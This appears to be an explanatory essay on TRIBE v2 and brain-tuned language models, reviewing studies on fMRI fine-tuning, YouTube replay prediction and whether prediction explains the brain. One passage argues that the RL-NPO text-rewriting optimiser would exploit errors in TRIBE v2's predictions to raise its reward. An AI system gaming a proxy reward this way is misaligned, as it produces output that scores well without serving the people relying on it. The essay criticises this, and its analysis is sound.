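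Brain-tuning seems to teach models something real about the brain. In *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), language models tuned on fMRI became better at predicting recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. If they had learned only the quirks of blood flow, they should not have improved at predicting fast electrical signals. But this result doesn't show whether tuned models get better at anything besides predicting brain activity, which is what they were tuned to do.

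In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva found that models that predicted brain activity less well also did worse on linguistic tasks. They used three small models: BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter relative of the Llama model in TRIBE v2. The brain scans came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from The Moth.

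Merlin and Toneva attached two output layers to each model, one that predicts words and one that predicts the reader's scan. The training loss combines the two:

total loss = 0.1 × word loss + 10 × brain loss.

The brain loss is the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity, averaged over voxels, so reducing it improves the predictions. The output layer for the scan learns to predict activity from the language model's embeddings by reducing this loss. But a "gradient reversal" step flips the direction of every adjustment the loss would make to the language model, so the model's weights change in ways that make the scan harder to predict from its embeddings.

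Squaring the correlation keeps the training from rewarding inverted predictions, which remove no information. A correlation of −0.3 contains as much information as one of 0.3, because anyone could recover the original prediction by flipping its sign.

This procedure might damage a language model for reasons unrelated to the brain, so Merlin and Toneva also applied it with the scans in shuffled order. Shuffled scans have no relation to the text, so any harm to that version of the model comes from the procedure itself. They then compared the two versions on more than 200 datasets, but only where both predicted words about equally well. For BERT on *Harry Potter*, that left six of the eight readers.

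The models that had lost brain information won fewer of these comparisons. The overall difference was statistically significant for BERT and Llama. It fell just short of significance for GPT-2 on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and GPT-2's results on the Moth stories were inconsistent, apparently because the procedure had removed less brain information there. A win rate also counts a narrow win as much as a wide one.

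Even so, damaging a model can't show that scans contain anything a good language model lacks. Better evidence comes from a third version, which Merlin and Toneva trained to predict scans better. It beat the version with shuffled scans in every setting. It did better than the original model in most settings and worse in some.

For building better AI, the relevant comparison is with the untouched model, since nobody would train a model on shuffled scans except as a control. The result is mildly encouraging. The whole *Harry Potter* recording is 1,211 images taken two seconds apart, or about 40 minutes per reader, and it's surprising that so little data helps at all. But the models are very weak by current standards, and a leading language model may already contain most of what scans could teach it.

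Another obstacle is that little of the information in a brain scan reaches the model. *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs* describes an attempt to tune language models on scans so that they would share people's moral biases. The raw scans could have more than 200,000 voxels and contained artifacts from eyes, noses and skulls. The researchers had planned to predict all this from the embedding of a single token, about 1,000 numbers, and concluded that this was too few to convey a useful signal.

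Some researchers hope that brain-like models will be safer as well as more capable. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) links a model's closer match with early visual cortex to resistance to sycophantic manipulation, in which a user pressures a model into agreeing with something false. It also cites a survey of 118 vision models by Hoak and colleagues, who found that more human-aligned models tend to be harder to fool with slightly altered images, but the relationship depends on how researchers measure alignment. Even if the link with early visual cortex holds up, TRIBE v2 would be poorly suited to using it, because it averages away the layout of the picture, which matters most in those areas.

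### Using TRIBE v2 to train other AI

The closest case of TRIBE v2 helping to train another AI system is a study in which Benchetrit and colleagues used its synthetic scans to train image decoders. This made the decoders better at interpreting scans. The improvement is impressive because, as they note, still photographs are far from TRIBE v2's training videos, which all contained natural motion. But it didn't give the decoders a new principle of how brains work or make them better at dealing with people.

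A hobby project called *RL-NPO* is more ambitious. It uses TRIBE v2 as the reward for rewriting text. Given a text and a target such as "memory" or "emotion", it rewrites the text repeatedly, keeping the versions whose predicted brain activity is closest to a pattern derived from material known to have a strong effect. Its creators write that fluent but shallow text can't score highly on this reward, although it can when another language model does the scoring.

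That is almost certainly wrong. An optimiser will use anything that raises the score, including errors in TRIBE v2's predictions. For example, Bladon and Bent's artificial images activated the model's face area more than a photograph of a real face did. Rewriting text in small steps is a slower search than adjusting pixels, which may limit the problem but won't remove it. Only a test on human readers could show whether the rewritten texts are more memorable or moving.

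### Predicting which moments people replay

TRIBE v2 already predicts one kind of reaction, the average change in blood oxygen. But "how people react" usually means what they do, such as laughing, buying something or watching again. Brain activity might help predict this behavior too. Earlier studies found that activity *measured* in a few dozen people, mostly in areas involved in reward, helped predict which songs would sell or which crowdfunding projects would succeed.

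Marketers began using *predicted* activity before anyone knew whether it works too. Four days after the release, Yesilyurt (2026), in *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO Tool*, presented a program that reads a web page aloud in a synthetic voice and runs TRIBE v2 on the recording. The program is meant to help the page rank higher in search results.

Barada Sahu and Shivesh Pandey tested the idea in July, in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*. YouTube shows which parts of a video viewers replay most, and they checked whether TRIBE v2's predicted brain activity rises at those moments. They describe the model as the winner of the Algonauts contest, but v1 won that contest, and they ran the public weights for v2.

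They used the first minute of 48 videos, including music, talks, comedy and science. For each second, they squared the predicted activity at each of the 20,484 points on the cortex, averaged the squares and took the square root. The result measures how far predicted activity across the whole cortex is from its baseline, whether above or below. With only two points, at 3 and −4, it would be √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5.

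Viewers often replay the start of a video, and the predicted activity often fades as a clip goes on. The two curves could therefore match even if the model had no information about which moments are interesting. To control for this, Sahu and Pandey fitted a quadratic curve to each series, subtracted it and correlated what was left.

| Signal | Average correlation with replays |
|---|---|
| TRIBE v2's predicted activity | 0.058 |
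| Loudness of the soundtrack | 0.040 |
| Motion in the picture | −0.061 |

TRIBE v2 did not do measurably better than a volume meter in the study. The correlations for the 48 videos averaged 0.058 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the standard error of the average is 0.33/√48, or about 0.048. The 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the average, is −0.04 to 0.15, which includes zero.

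This doesn't prove that the effect is zero. Sahu and Pandey had set 0.10 as the smallest correlation worth caring about, and their 90% interval for the true average extends above that, to about 0.14. But even a correlation of 0.14 would account for only 2% of the variation in replays, so the model would be of little practical use. Halving the uncertainty would take about 190 videos.

The average could also hide differences between kinds of video. The correlation was 0.25 for comedy and −0.21 for education, but with four videos in each group, the standard error is about 0.17, so both numbers could easily be due to chance.

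The researchers tried to make the prediction work by looking separately at visual, auditory, frontal and parietal areas, at areas that respond to important events, and at the signed activity of areas involved in judging value. None of these attempts succeeded. They also trained a model to predict replays from the full pattern of TRIBE v2's output. At first this seemed to work very well, with a correlation of 0.47 on videos left out of training.

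That result came from replay patterns that videos share, rather than from the content of each video. Suppose viewers of nearly every video replay a moment ten seconds in, just after the introduction. A model can learn that timing from the training videos and do well on a new one without using its content. Sahu and Pandey found that the average replay curve of the other videos, with no brain predictions involved, also scored 0.47. After they subtracted a more flexible curve, the trained model's score fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched other videos' replays just as well (0.15). A commercial "engagement predictor" tested with a simpler check could be predicting only the average replay curve.

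### What the replay test leaves open

The released model covers only the cortex, so it leaves out the nucleus accumbens, the reward area deep in the brain that was most prominent in the earlier studies of songs and crowdfunding. Predictions for that area might track replays better.

Replays are also a strange measure of reaction, because people go back when they missed a word, want to copy a step in a recipe, or heard from a friend that they should watch the part at 0:45. The odd-numbered and even-numbered points on each replay curve agree closely (a reliability of 0.82), but this mainly shows that the curves are smooth, since neighbouring points on any smooth curve agree. It is therefore weak support for Sahu and Pandey's argument that noise in the replay data can't explain their result. A better check would compare replays by two separate groups of viewers, which YouTube's public data doesn't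 allow.

The study also has no scans of people watching these videos. If real brain activity doesn't predict replays either, errors in TRIBE v2 don't explain the failure.

Sahu and Pandey instead suggest that training on a group pulls the predictions toward an average response and removes details needed to forecast behaviour. They found a hint of video-specific information about replays in V-JEPA 2's embeddings (0.12 for the right video against 0.05 for others) that was missing from the predicted brain activity. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference was borderline (p = 0.06), although it was clearer with a second version of the video embeddings (p = 0.004). When they built their own encoding models for four individuals, agreement among the four predictions didn't track replays either (−0.04). Separate models should have helped at least a little if averaging were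 the main problem, though four fairly simple models are a limited test.

There is also a more general reason to doubt this way of forecasting behaviour. Everything in TRIBE v2's output comes from the embeddings, so predicting brain responses first can help only by making useful information in the embeddings easier to use. That might be worthwhile when data on behaviour are scarce. But YouTube has data on billions of views, and 25 people's brain scans would add little to a model trained directly on those.

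### Knowing what someone means or wants

Understanding a person usually means understanding them as an individual. If someone says "it's cold in here", they may want the window closed or be making conversation. A friend can often tell which from knowing the speaker and watching what they do next.

TRIBE v2 has no input or output for this kind of information. Given the sentence, it would predict the brain activity of an average person hearing it, not the speaker's. The prediction would be the same whether the speaker was hinting or chatting, unless the words or tone of voice differed.

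D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the model has a fundamental limitation because it treats the brain as a "passive observer" rather than "an active agent producing behavior". Wanting something is closely tied to acting, but the people in the training data lay still and watched *Friends*. The model also leaves out touch, smell and balance, along with development and illness.

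TRIBE v2 also can't read mental states from brain activity, as a columnist noted in The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* (2026). Even a decoding model such as Meta's Brain2Qwerty needs recordings of the person's brain. An assistant on a phone has no such recordings, so it has to infer what people want from what they say and do.

*The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva, 2025) provides the best evidence that brain data could help AI with social understanding. The researchers tuned a model that takes sound and video to predict activity in the superior temporal sulcus, an area important for social perception, in people watching *Friends*. The tuned model became better at predicting activity there and at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms.

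Sarcasm is a good test because the speaker doesn't mean the words literally. But Policzer and colleagues acknowledge that the task was close to the training material. A model that learns to spot sarcasm in a sitcom, where the delivery is exaggerated, may not recognise it in a tired colleague. The gain also came from changing the AI model itself, a step that TRIBE v2 leaves out by design. If the approach scales up, it would be a modest step toward AI that understands people, but that step would come from brain-tuning rather than from TRIBE v2.

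Training on text and human feedback has made language models much better at working out what people mean. Llama already had some of that ability before Meta put it into TRIBE v2. The trained mapping converts Llama's embeddings into predicted blood-oxygen levels, which doesn't make Llama better at understanding people.

### Whether prediction can explain anything

Neuroscientists disagree about the related question of whether models like TRIBE v2 help *scientists* understand the *brain*. Karl Friston of University College London told IBM Think that large generative models, by construction, "cannot advance our understanding of the brain" because "to understand is to explain". Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania called it a central misconception to confuse AI's ability to predict with an ability to understand.

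King takes the opposite view, calling AI a "paradigm shift" for neuroscience. D'Ascoli is enthusiastic about applications, which he thinks researchers have barely begun to explore. Two IBM researchers take positions in between. Takuya Ito compares large AI models to a new imaging technology. Stanislaw Wozniak thinks they are useful for finding patterns in huge amounts of data, but warns that AI learns differently from the brain and copes much less well with the unexpected.

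Friston and Kording are right that predicting and explaining are different. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained tides by the pull of the moon and sun. TRIBE version 1 came near the noise ceiling in areas that process sound, but Strawa found almost no map of pitch in the auditory cortex of version 2. That map is one of the best-known facts about how the area works, and better scores alone would not have revealed that it was nearly absent from the model.

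"By construction" goes too far, because a predictive model can help researchers judge explanations even though it can't be one on its own. Tide tables did this by giving Newton's theory something exact to account for. Encoding models have already helped researchers judge predictive coding, a theory that Friston has done much to promote. Antonello and Huth's comparison with German translation greatly weakened one popular argument for the theory, which is progress in understanding the brain. King told The Decoder that predictive coding is hard to make precise enough to test.

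Whether prediction is enough without explanation depends on the goal. A marketer who wants to forecast replays needs only a forecast that works, which TRIBE v2 hasn't provided. An engineer who wants to borrow a principle from the brain needs an explanation, because a list of 20,484 predicted responses contains no design to copy.

Ito's comparison with an imaging technology is probably the fairest, with one important difference. A microscope can reveal something nobody expected because the light comes from the cell itself. TRIBE v2's predictions come from patterns in earlier scans, so a surprising prediction may be a discovery or a mistake, and researchers have to scan a real brain to find out which. King and his colleagues acknowledged to IBM Think that the model's predictions still need experimental testing.
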